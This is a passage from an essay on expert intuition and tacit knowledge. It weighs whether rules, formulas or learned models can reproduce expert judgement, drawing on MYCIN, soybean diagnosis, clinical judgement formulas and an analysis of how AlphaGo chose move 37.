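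The story of Cook Ding is a better argument, but it only counts against rules that list separate cases. A list of instructions such as "if the gap is 4 millimetres wide, turn the wrist 10 degrees" would miss the cases between those it lists. Equations do not have this problem. If x = 1 − y/2 and y = 1 − x/2, each quantity depends on the other, but the two equations state the relationship exactly, and both hold only when x and y are 2/3. Physicists use equations for planets that all pull on one another, and predicate logic can include such equations once it has a vocabulary for real numbers.

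Cheng would not accept this reply, because Cheng counts formal logic and mathematical formulas as discrete too, and likens describing a continuous process with them to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles. But a formula made of separate signs can describe something continuous without leaving gaps. For example, the equation x² + y² = 1 is true of every point on a circle and no others.

A better argument for Cheng would be that there are more continuous relationships than formulas, so some relationships have no exact formula in any given language. This is true, but a formula can approximate any continuous relationship over a limited range as closely as we like. Such an approximation is usually enough to reproduce a yes-or-no judgement, except in borderline cases. It may not be enough to predict exactly where Cook Ding's knife will go, since small errors can grow quickly when everything affects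 everything else.

The argument is weaker still for language models, which run on digital computers and use numbers with finitely many digits. Cheng accepts that people understand every step of the mathematics behind them. Someone could in principle write those steps in predicate logic. The result would be too long for anyone to read, but an explanation based on length is the kind Cheng wanted to replace.

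Cheng also takes decades of failed attempts to write down experts' knowledge as a sign that it cannot be done in principle. But the chessboard puzzle was hard for automated provers for decades too, and nothing about a chessboard varies continuously. The dog-show judge's cues are either present or absent, yet a list of if-then rules for them still has 352,716 entries. Repeated failures and long lists can therefore have causes other than continuous variation.

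Still, Cheng is right that an expert may respond to something we have no words for, as does the man who recognises his sister's voice on the telephone. We could add a predicate that is true of a sound if it sounds like his sister, but this would only name what we wanted to explain. We could also describe the sound wave in numbers, but someone reading them probably wouldn't learn what he hears in it. The expressibility claim is most plausible if it means that nobody can state briefly and in familiar terms what he responds to.

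### The same answers from different processes

A short, familiar statement may also fail to describe how a judge reaches her answers. The sentence about 11 different cues matches the dog-show judge's answers perfectly, but she could reach them in several ways. She might unconsciously count the cues and say yes at 11. Or she might pair each present cue with an absent one and say yes if a present one is left over. With 21 cues, pairing always gives the same answer as counting, but she can do it without counting, just as a host can see that there are more guests than chairs without knowing the number of either.

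Predicate logic can describe both processes. For the first, we could write that the judge's count goes up by one whenever she reaches a cue that is present, and otherwise stays the same. For the second, we could write that she sets aside one present cue and one absent cue at each step until one kind runs out. At most one of these descriptions is true of her, and we can't tell which from her answers about dogs with 21 cues. The same uncertainty applies to logical patterns that researchers extract from a Go-playing network, if they know only that the patterns match its outputs.

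A change to the task can distinguish the two processes. Suppose the judge learns to look for one more cue, and then sees a dog with 11 of the 22 cues. She will say yes if she is counting to 11, but no if she is pairing cues, because none will be left over.

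## Have rules taken from experts reproduced their judgement?

The dog-show judge is imaginary, so we could decide which cues she uses. From the 1970s onwards, programmers building expert systems had to find the rules that real experts use, usually by asking them. How well this should work depends on what expert intuition is.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon thought that intuition is recognition. On his theory, experts store a great many patterns over years of practice, along with information about what to do when each one occurs. When a situation matches a pattern, that information comes to mind without the expert being aware of the matching, much as a friend's name does when you see her face.

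Much of the evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players, including some of the world's best, to think aloud while choosing a move. The grandmasters chose better moves than weaker but experienced players, but did not look much further ahead. De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and had them reconstruct it from memory. The strongest players placed more than 90% of the pieces correctly, and the weakest about half.

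William Chase and Simon developed this experiment in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking for five seconds at a position of about two dozen pieces from the middle of a real game, the master correctly replaced about 16, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. So the master's advantage came from knowing arrangements that occur in real games, not simply from a better memory. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

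Chase and Simon tested only three people. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon found that masters remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, which is compatible with the theory because a few familiar patterns will turn up by chance. A more serious limitation is that these experiments test how well players remember positions, not how they choose moves. A master may remember a position well because he understands it, not the other way round.

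If Simon is right, each pattern could in principle become an if-then rule, and enough rules would reproduce the expert's judgement. But nobody can list 50,000 patterns on request, because a pattern comes to mind only when something matches it. An interviewer is therefore likely to get an incomplete list, and to learn more by watching the expert work through cases.

### Intuition as skill without rules

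The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, gave a different account in *Mind over Machine* (1986), which describes five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. An expert sees what to do without following rules or choosing a goal and a plan, because the whole situation resembles others she has experienced.

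The brothers report that US Air Force instructors taught student pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. Psychologists who recorded the instructors' eye movements found that they didn't follow this order themselves, or any other that the psychologists could identify. The Dreyfuses also had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests he could play well without much conscious calculation, though he could equally have been recognising patterns in the way Simon describes.

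The Dreyfuses argued that an expert who has to state her rules will fall back on those she learned as a beginner. They thought a program that used these rules might become competent, but that adding more rules would not make it an expert. They allowed exceptions for tasks such as choosing the components for a computer order, which people also do by calculating.

This differs slightly from the expressibility claim. Hubert Dreyfus accepted that physical laws describe the brain. He pointed out that equations also describe the planets, but planets do not solve equations as they go round the sun.

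### Intuition as compiled reasoning

On a third view, an expert once reasoned step by step, and practice has turned the steps into a fast routine. In 1982, the psychologist John Anderson described two ways this could happen. A beginner has to recall each instruction and work out how to apply it, but practice builds the instructions into the procedure, so she no longer needs to recall them. Practice also merges steps that always follow one another. Anderson called the two changes together *knowledge compilation*, after compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run directly. Knowledge compilation could explain why people who have often dialled a telephone number sometimes can't say what it is.

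Practice can also replace reasoning with memory. In 1988, Gordon Logan reported an experiment in which people checked sums such as A + 2 = C, meaning that C comes two letters after A. At first they took longer for larger numbers, which suggests that they were counting through the alphabet. After a lot of practice with the same sums, the size of the number made little difference. Practised people had to count again when Logan and Stuart Klapp later switched them to new letters. They had learned the answers rather than become very fast at counting, so what began as reasoning had become something like Simon's recognition.

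| Theory | Rules that an expert dictates | Rules that someone extracts from her decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Incomplete, but better as the list grows | Can match her answers if there are enough cases |
| Skill without rules | A beginner's rules, which stay below her level | Also fall short, except in narrow tasks that people do by calculating |
| Compiled reasoning | Correct but short, without the reasons that once supported them | Can match her answers, but don't reveal the lost steps |

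### Knowledge that people don't put into words

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His favourite example was recognising a face. A witness who cannot describe a face may still be able to put together a likeness from a police collection of noses, mouths and other features. But she must match each picture to what she remembers, and cannot say how she does it. Polanyi thought that in such cases people attend *from* the details *to* the whole, so they know the details only through their contribution to it.

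In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins argued that knowledge is tacit for different reasons. *Relational* tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people deal with one another, for example when they keep a secret or don't realise what a listener needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as in keeping a bicycle upright. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Riding a bicycle in traffic also requires collective knowledge, because traffic conventions differ from place to place and change over time.

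Relational knowledge can become explicit if circumstances change, and Collins thought scientists could in principle describe somatic skills too. He saw no way to make collective knowledge explicit. In the early 1970s, he had studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that none succeeded using published instructions alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of what those people passed on may have been easy to write down once somebody realised it mattered.

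The skill of telling whether day-old chicks are male or female, which people used to learn over months or years of practice, may depend partly on a feature that takes one sentence to describe. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked a man who had sexed chicks for 50 years where to look, and wrote simple instructions about the shape of one small bump. The instructions raised novices' accuracy on a set of photographs from about 60% to 84%, while professionals scored about 72%. The photographs included many difficult cases, and professionals are far more accurate with live chicks.

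### A program that prescribed antibiotics

MYCIN is a much larger test of rules from experts. Researchers at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. Its if-then rules linked findings about a patient to conclusions, with numbers for the strength of the evidence. For example, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, one rule assigns a strength of 0.4, where 1 means certainty, to the conclusion that *E. coli* may be the cause. The rules drew on specialists' experience, published cases, and hospital records.

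*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a blinded test. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases of meningitis, and the researchers wrote a summary of each. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from these summaries. The researchers added what the patients' own doctors had prescribed, making ten prescriptions for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing that one came from a computer.

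| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which a majority of raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
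| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The student did so much worse that, even with only ten cases, MYCIN's rules are unlikely to have been just those of a beginner.

The result doesn't show that MYCIN reproduced any particular expert's judgement, because the experts disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four raters prescribed penicillin, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. Yu and colleagues attribute part of MYCIN's success to things a doctor cannot easily match, such as never forgetting a rare disease. Its builders did not claim that it thought like a doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a program can give advice without being a psychological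 model.

The summaries also left out part of a doctor's work. MYCIN could use the fact that a patient had purple spots on the skin, but a person had to see the spots and decide they were worth writing down. The Dreyfuses could argue that much of an expert's intuition lies in that step. The Stanford specialists also saw only the summaries, so the test probably favoured MYCIN.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

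William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. He had expected the rules to contain what the experts knew, but they left out the reasons behind the rules and the strategy for using them, as he explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without any information about bones or teeth, but it could not explain to a student why the rule was correct.

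The order of conditions could also matter for reasons the rules didn't state. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but MYCIN treated age like any other condition. It also considered possible kinds of meningitis in the order programmers happened to enter the rules, whereas a doctor may have good reasons to consider one kind first.

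The doctors seem to have skipped the missing steps, rather than reasoned through them and forgotten to mention them. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they had consciously taken. Clancey suggests that doctors skip such steps because they rarely change from case to case. Someone deciding whether to give a child tetracycline doesn't need to think every time about how it affects bones.

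This fits the theory of compiled reasoning only if the doctors once used the missing steps. A student who simply learns that children should not have tetracycline has no reasoning steps to compile. A doctor's inability to justify a rule therefore doesn't show whether the doctor once reasoned through it.

According to Clancey, doctors use causal explanations mainly to deal with surprises and to check a diagnosis they have already made. If a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth turns up in the heart, a doctor might ask how it got there and whether the patient has had dental work recently. An explanation she works out after reaching a diagnosis can therefore lead her to keep or abandon that diagnosis. Like the chess player's proof, the explanation may become part of the basis for a judgement it did not produce.

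A false explanation can also help people learn a correct rule. Medical students used to hear that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited this explanation, but the rule still holds. A doctor who learned it this way might reach a diagnosis by a reliable rule and sincerely give a false reason for it.

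Some of MYCIN's rules contained more than the experts had put into words. The rule about protein in the spinal fluid is a table of five ranges, each with numbers for and against several kinds of meningitis. An expert gave Clancey a much simpler version. If the protein is below 40, he thinks of a viral infection, and if it is above 100, he thinks of a bacterial infection, a fungal infection or tuberculosis. The table is easier for a program to use, but the simpler version may be closer to what he thinks when he sees a patient.

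In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think he should have called them the team's representations of what three of its doctors knew. He had also treated the reasons behind the rules as objective facts that the program lacked. By 1993, he saw these reasons more as a record of why people had designed the rules as they did, and thought different circumstances could call for different reasons.

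### Rules that experts gave and rules from cases

MYCIN's evaluation couldn't show how much the experts had left out, because it didn't compare their rules with any others. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set came from plant pathologists who described how they made diagnoses. A computer program produced the other from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

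In 1983, Michalski, Davis and colleagues reported results for both sets of rules on 340 cases in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. The system described each plant with up to 41 features, such as the weather and the colour of the seeds, and chose among 17 diseases. The rules from the pathologists' descriptions ranked the correct disease first in 71.8% of cases, and the rules from examples did so in 97.6%. When an answer counted as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere in the system's short list of suggestions, the scores were 96.9% and 100%. So the pathologists' rules usually identified the right disease as a possibility, but were worse than the rules from examples at ranking it first.

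This suggests that the pathologists' decisions contained information that their descriptions left out. But part of the gap may come from how the researchers turned the descriptions into rules. The pathologists distinguished important symptoms from ones that merely confirm a diagnosis. To turn this into numbers, the researchers assumed that the important symptoms should provide 80% of the evidence and the others 20%, and took an average within each group.

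Downy mildew, for example, grows on the underside of leaves. This is one of its important symptoms, and Michalski and colleagues write that a plant missing any important symptom probably has something else. In their worked example, the mildew is on the upper side, but the plant meets six of the seven important conditions and one of the two confirming ones. Its score is therefore 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.79. The threshold is 0.65, so the system still suggests downy mildew as an alternative. The pathologists had described the disease correctly, but averaging gave a crucial symptom too little weight.

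The learned rules did not always resemble a pathologist's description either. The rule for purple seed stain has two alternative sets of conditions. The first includes purple seeds among several other conditions. The second requires only that the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size. This may have been enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other diseases in the study, but it is hard to believe that a pathologist who saw purple seeds would ignore their colour when making the diagnosis.

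The learning program also depended on people, who chose the 41 features and the possible values for each. Its success shows that rules could combine those features better than the pathologists' descriptions did, but not that a computer could have discovered which features to look for. Anyone repeating the comparison would also need to be careful about the data. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), an email that researchers passed on, discusses differences between the 1980 paper and two later versions of the soybean files.

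### A formula that beats the judge it copies

Psychologists had already tried a simpler way to copy a judge without asking how she decides. They took a weighted formula like the one for judging dogs and chose the weights that brought its results closest to her ratings of many cases. Because they used only her ratings to set the weights, they didn't need to know which ratings were right.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg applied this method to 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas, and most of the psychologists were less accurate than their own formula.

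The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist may rate the same patient differently when she is tired or has just seen a more disturbed patient, but a formula always gives the same answer to the same scores. Suppose the ratings have a correlation of R with the formula, and the ways in which they depart from it have nothing to do with the right answer. Then:

judge's accuracy = R × formula's accuracy

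Accuracy here means correlation with the correct diagnosis. If R is 0.8 and the formula's accuracy is 0.5, the judge's accuracy is 0.4. The formula keeps only what is systematic in her ratings. It would do worse than the judge if she noticed something important that it omits, such as a rare combination of scores.

A weighted sum can closely match the answers of a judge who doesn't use one, so a close match doesn't show that the psychologists were unconsciously adding up weighted scores. Suppose a judge says yes only if cues A and B are both present, and each is present independently in half of the cases. If we count a yes or a present cue as 1, and a no or an absent cue as 0, the best-fitting formula is half of A plus half of B, minus a quarter. Its correlation with her answers is about 0.82. If we treat every result above one half as a yes, the formula gives exactly the same answers as she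 does.

In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested formulas with random weights on Goldberg's patients, making sure only that each weight had the correct sign. These formulas had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, almost the same as the formulas fitted to the psychologists. Giving every score equal weight raised the correlation to 0.34. The psychologists' particular weights therefore contributed very little to the fitted formulas' success, so that success is poor evidence that the weights describe how the psychologists thought.

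Paul Hoffman had anticipated the problem in 1960 when he called such formulas *paramorphic*, meaning that they can describe how a judge's answers relate to her information without describing how she reached them. Yuan (2026) makes a similar point in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* about computer models that learn from experts' actions, since different ways of reasoning can lead to similar actions.

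A fitted formula can at least help to test what a judge says about herself, as in the experiment on rental homes.

### How much of a preference can criteria capture?

These older studies used small sets of features that people had chosen in advance. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a far larger comparison, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements about them from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism, academic research and humour. The judgements were decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted or which stories readers voted for.

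The researchers used three kinds of model to divide 42 prediction tasks into parts. The first relied only on *verifiable* criteria, which a program can check, such as whether a change to some software makes a test fail. The second added *articulable* criteria, which the researchers stated in words for a language model to apply, such as whether every inference in a mathematical argument is justified. The third was a language model trained on the texts and decisions themselves, and it could also use the criteria. Whatever it could predict that the other two could not might be tacit.

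A model's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one, and guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories, the stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, which are 0.165 and 0.292 above guessing. The criteria therefore achieved about 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

In software, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria stated in words captured at least 85% of the predictable preference, though the share was lower for some individual tasks. In humour, creative writing and academic research, the share ranged from 61% to 85%. Surprisingly, stated criteria captured about 85% of the predictable votes on jokes. On a mathematics website, checks of correctness were almost no help in predicting which answers were accepted, and criteria stated in words did better.

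The gap remained after the researchers used four automatic methods to find more criteria, improved the wording, and estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add. This matters because the gap would mean little if they had simply missed some good criteria. They also tried to remove misleading clues that the full model might exploit, such as when a text was posted. Two people who looked at texts that only the full model had rated highly often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but often found it hard to describe them further.

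Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured what people know tacitly. No experts in these fields wrote criteria for the study, so the gap might shrink if they did. But the criteria may sometimes capture less than the figures suggest. One of the strongest criteria for jokes was how likely people are to share them. A language model can apply this criterion without anyone having explained what makes a joke worth sharing, just as a predicate for "sounds like his sister" can name a quality without saying what it consists in.

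Most of the decisions also came from groups. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge is collective. But thousands of readers may vote for a story for different reasons, in which case no single process or basis lies behind the total. Choices by expert editors and prize juries were easier to capture in words than popular votes. This counts against the view that greater expertise always makes judgements harder to state, though juries may also have published criteria to follow.

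### Recognition, rules or forgotten reasoning?

Simon and the Dreyfuses agree that experts can't simply list everything they respond to, and the soybean study supports this. They disagree about whether other rules could do better, and here the evidence is more favourable to Simon. Rules derived from cases diagnosed soybean diseases very accurately, and MYCIN's rules performed at the level of specialists. The strongest version of the Dreyfuses' prediction, that rules cannot get beyond competence, is therefore hard to defend for these tasks.

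But in both cases, people had already turned the patient or the plant into a list of features. The Dreyfuses can still say that experts see the relevant features in ways that no rules capture. The gap in the 2026 study fits this view, but Simon would also expect it if experts know thousands of patterns and the criteria cover only some of them. The full model doesn't settle the matter, because predicting a preference without stated criteria doesn't show how people form it.

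None of these studies can easily distinguish recognition from compiled reasoning. Clancey's doctors might have forgotten steps they once took, or might never have taken them. To tell which, researchers would have to follow students as they become doctors and see whether they first use the reasons and later stop. They could also give experienced doctors unfamiliar cases, as Logan and Klapp gave people new letters, and see whether the old steps return.

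The same problem arises with the chess player. She might have worked through the colouring argument as a student and practised similar puzzles until she could answer at once, in which case her written proof would resemble how she used to think. Or she might have learned from many such puzzles which ones were impossible without ever hearing why, and the proof would be new to her. Either way, she would say "impossible" within seconds, and the same rule could fit her answers.

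## What is known about why AlphaGo chose a move?

Nobody recorded what went on in the chess player's head, so different accounts of her judgement can all fit her answers. But engineers can save every number AlphaGo calculates when choosing a move. They can therefore say a good deal about how it made the choice, though they still have to interpret the numbers.

### How the 2016 program worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A position typically allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo plays by examining only a small selection of them.

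The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the move the human had played. On new positions, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. Its probabilities therefore estimate what a strong player would do, not which move is best. DeepMind also trained a version to win games against earlier copies of itself, and it beat the original in more than 80% of their games. But AlphaGo as a whole played better with the original. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

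The *value network* takes a position and returns a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised their results and did badly on new positions. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

Nobody wrote rules about good strategy for either network. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, combined more than 8,000 factors to evaluate a position. Michael Nielsen's *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* describes one factor, which lowered a rook's value if a pawn of its own colour stood in front of it, but lowered it less if the pawn could move out of the way by capturing something. An engineer could cite this factor as part of the reason Deep Blue preferred a position. AlphaGo's weights come from billions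 of tiny automatic adjustments, and Nielsen writes that the policy network becomes good at the game for reasons that no one really understands.

AlphaGo combines the networks in a *tree search*. It runs many thousands of simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. At each position s along the line, it picks the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

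Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the lines searched through the move so far. P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is how many times the program has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c was 5 when AlphaGo played the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The second term, u, is a bonus for moves a person would be likely to play, and it shrinks as the program tries a move more often. So the search at first follows the policy network and later depends more on the evaluations.

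When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives a number v. The program also plays the game out to the end using a crude policy that takes two millionths of a second per move, and records the result z as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It combines them as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gives both equal weight. The program then updates the averages and counts for every move in the line. At the end of the search, it plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a few lucky simulations can inflate an average.

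### One choice in invented numbers

Suppose AlphaGo has run 100 simulations from a position, each starting with move A or move B. Most people would play A, and B is unusual. The numbers are invented, except for c = 5 and λ = 0.5.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network's probability, P | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Times tried, N | 80 | 20 |
| Average from the value network | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average from the fast games | 0.25 | 0.20 |
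| Combined average, Q | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Bonus, u | 5 × 0.60 × 10/81 ≈ 0.37 | 5 × 0.10 × 10/21 ≈ 0.24 |
| Q + u | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The next simulation tries B. At the end of the line the value network gives 0.40, but the fast game ends in a loss, so V is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.30. This lowers B's average from 0.30 to about 0.27 and its total to about 0.50. That is still more than A's total, so the program tries B again. If this pattern continues for thousands of simulations, the program will end up having tried B more often than A, and AlphaGo will play B.

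On the fast games alone, A looks slightly better than B. To test whether the value network made the difference, an engineer could set λ to 1, so that only the fast games count, and run the search again. If the program now plays A, its original choice depended on the value network. "AlphaGo played B because the value network rated the resulting positions highly" would then be a faithful explanation, but it wouldn't identify what the network responded to in those positions.

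Silver and colleagues used tests of this kind to measure how each part affected the program's overall strength. The full single-machine version had a rating of 2,890. Without the value network the rating fell to 2,416, and without the fast games it fell to 2,177. The policy network alone, with no search, reached 1,517. On this scale, a player rated 230 points above an opponent wins about 79% of the time. All the parts mattered, but a rating is an average over many games, so a part that matters on average may have made no difference to a particular move.

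Silver and colleagues also published the numbers behind one move, from an informal game against Fan Hui. The policy network gave a probability of 60% to a move at the bottom of the board and 35% to an invasion of the lower right corner. The value network rated the invasion highest, with a 54% chance of winning, and rated the move at the bottom very low. AlphaGo chose the invasion. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, a philosophy paper, discusses these numbers and explains that a person might prefer the move at the bottom because it secures territory and keeps the initiative. Those reasons come from a human player's knowledge of Go and do not appear in the published numbers.

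In later versions, DeepMind merged the two networks into one, which made the program stronger. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* suggests that this also made the program harder to explain, which is plausible because the same internal calculations now produce both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. But the merged network still outputs the two separately, so an engineer can see when they favour different moves.

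### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous move in March 2016, in its match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. DeepMind had enlarged the networks since the Fan Hui match and trained the value network on games played by the full program, but the design was otherwise similar.

In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo's move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Players were conventionally taught to avoid this because it lets the opponent take more territory underneath. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's creative moves in this game surprised the expert commentators.

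After the game, David Silver looked up the program's calculations and found that it had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in ten thousand. Fan Hui repeats the figure in a comment published by Google Arts & Culture and says that no experienced human player would have played the move. The figure is the policy network's estimate, based on the games it learned from, and nobody has counted how often people play such a move. The low estimate also can't be the reason AlphaGo chose move 37, because a move with a low probability gets a smaller bonus, which makes AlphaGo less likely to choose it.

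The selection formula shows how the search could still reach such a move. With the settings from the Fan Hui match, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0005 × √N(s), which is 0.005 after 100 simulations and 0.05 after 10,000. In an even game, the averages of the familiar moves may be close to zero and their bonuses will have shrunk, so 0.05 could be enough for the search to try the move once. If the evaluations are good, the move's average rises and the search keeps returning to it.

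AlphaGo's design implies that it played move 37 because the positions the move led to were evaluated well enough to outweigh the low probability the policy network gave it. Someone with the full record could also find out whether the value network or the fast games mattered more, and which replies the search examined. But none of this would identify the features of those positions that made the value network rate them as it did.

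*Challenge Match*, DeepMind's published commentary on the match, has the same gap. It gives AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning at various points, along with lines of play the program recommended. In the fifth game, for example, the estimate was 56% after White's move 26, which the commentary describes as protecting a corner while reducing Black's prospects at the top. The program produced the percentage, but people wrote the description. The American Go E-Journal reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo was confident of winning the second game from about halfway through. The professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, and a high estimate gave them no reason to think it was AlphaGo.

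It is unclear how much move 37 mattered. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* points out that the move didn't win the game by itself, and that one expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed it steadily ahead, and at the time there was no stronger player who could settle the disagreement.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) used KataGo, a free program that can beat top professionals, to analyse the game. KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played move 37, as AlphaGo did. KataGo's main developer has since said that a recent version of its network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, and that the move hardly changes either side's chances of winning. Several alternatives were about as good.

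This makes it less likely that move 37 depended on deep calculation. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and its network proposes the move almost immediately, although the 2016 policy network, which was trained on human games, nearly ruled it out. This also means there may be no striking reason why AlphaGo chose move 37 over another move. If several moves had almost equal evaluations, a small difference could have settled the choice.

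### Lines that read like an argument

A line of play from the search resembles an argument. For example, Black plays here, White has to answer there, and Black captures three stones. A reader can check each step and look for a better reply. But most lines stop long before the end of the game, at a position the program evaluates as good for Black. The reader has to accept that evaluation without support, like a premise. A strong player may agree with it at a glance, but then she is relying on her own intuition.

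The fast games reach the end, so each has a definite winner. But the moves in them are often poor, and no single game shows much. The average result over thousands of games affects the program's choice.

*How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* quotes the mathematician Attila Egri-Nagy and the professional Go player Antti Törmänen, who say that a program's lines of play are most useful when a person could have thought of the idea but missed an important move later in the sequence. More often, they say, the program's choice comes from a superior judgement of the whole board, which is hard to explain in human terms. They also point out that a perfect player would give every position a winning chance of 0%, 50% or 100%. A figure such as 56% therefore expresses uncertainty about the outcome, and nobody could derive it from the rules of Go.

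In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit observes that AlphaGo's search is easy to present to someone else because it consists of sequences of positions, while the network's output is more like a feeling that depends on experience of a huge number of games. If people demanded an explanation of that feeling, programmers could easily modify AlphaGo to find a few continuations that agree with it. These might well convince someone, but they would give only a superficial understanding of why AlphaGo evaluates the position as it does, because the program would have selected them for agreeing with the evaluation.

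Suppose that 600 of 1,000 fast games from some position end in a win for Black. A programmer could show a sceptic five wins in which the same black stone turns out to be useful. All five are possible continuations, and the sceptic may conclude that the network favours Black because of this stone. But the programmer could just as easily have picked five of the 400 losses and made the stone look like a mistake.

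The line that the search explored most often, by contrast, was part of the process that led to the move. It can still mislead, because the search spends most of its time on moves that the networks favour. Finding the line persuasive is therefore not independent evidence that the networks are right.

Kulveit thinks people do something similar when they reach a conclusion by intuition and then produce an argument for it. To check for this, he suggests seeing whether they still hold the conclusion after someone refutes the argument, which is much the same test as the one for the chess player's proof.

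### Looking inside the networks

To find out why a network rates a position highly, researchers have to examine the numbers inside it. Most of this work is on later programs, especially AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without using any human games.

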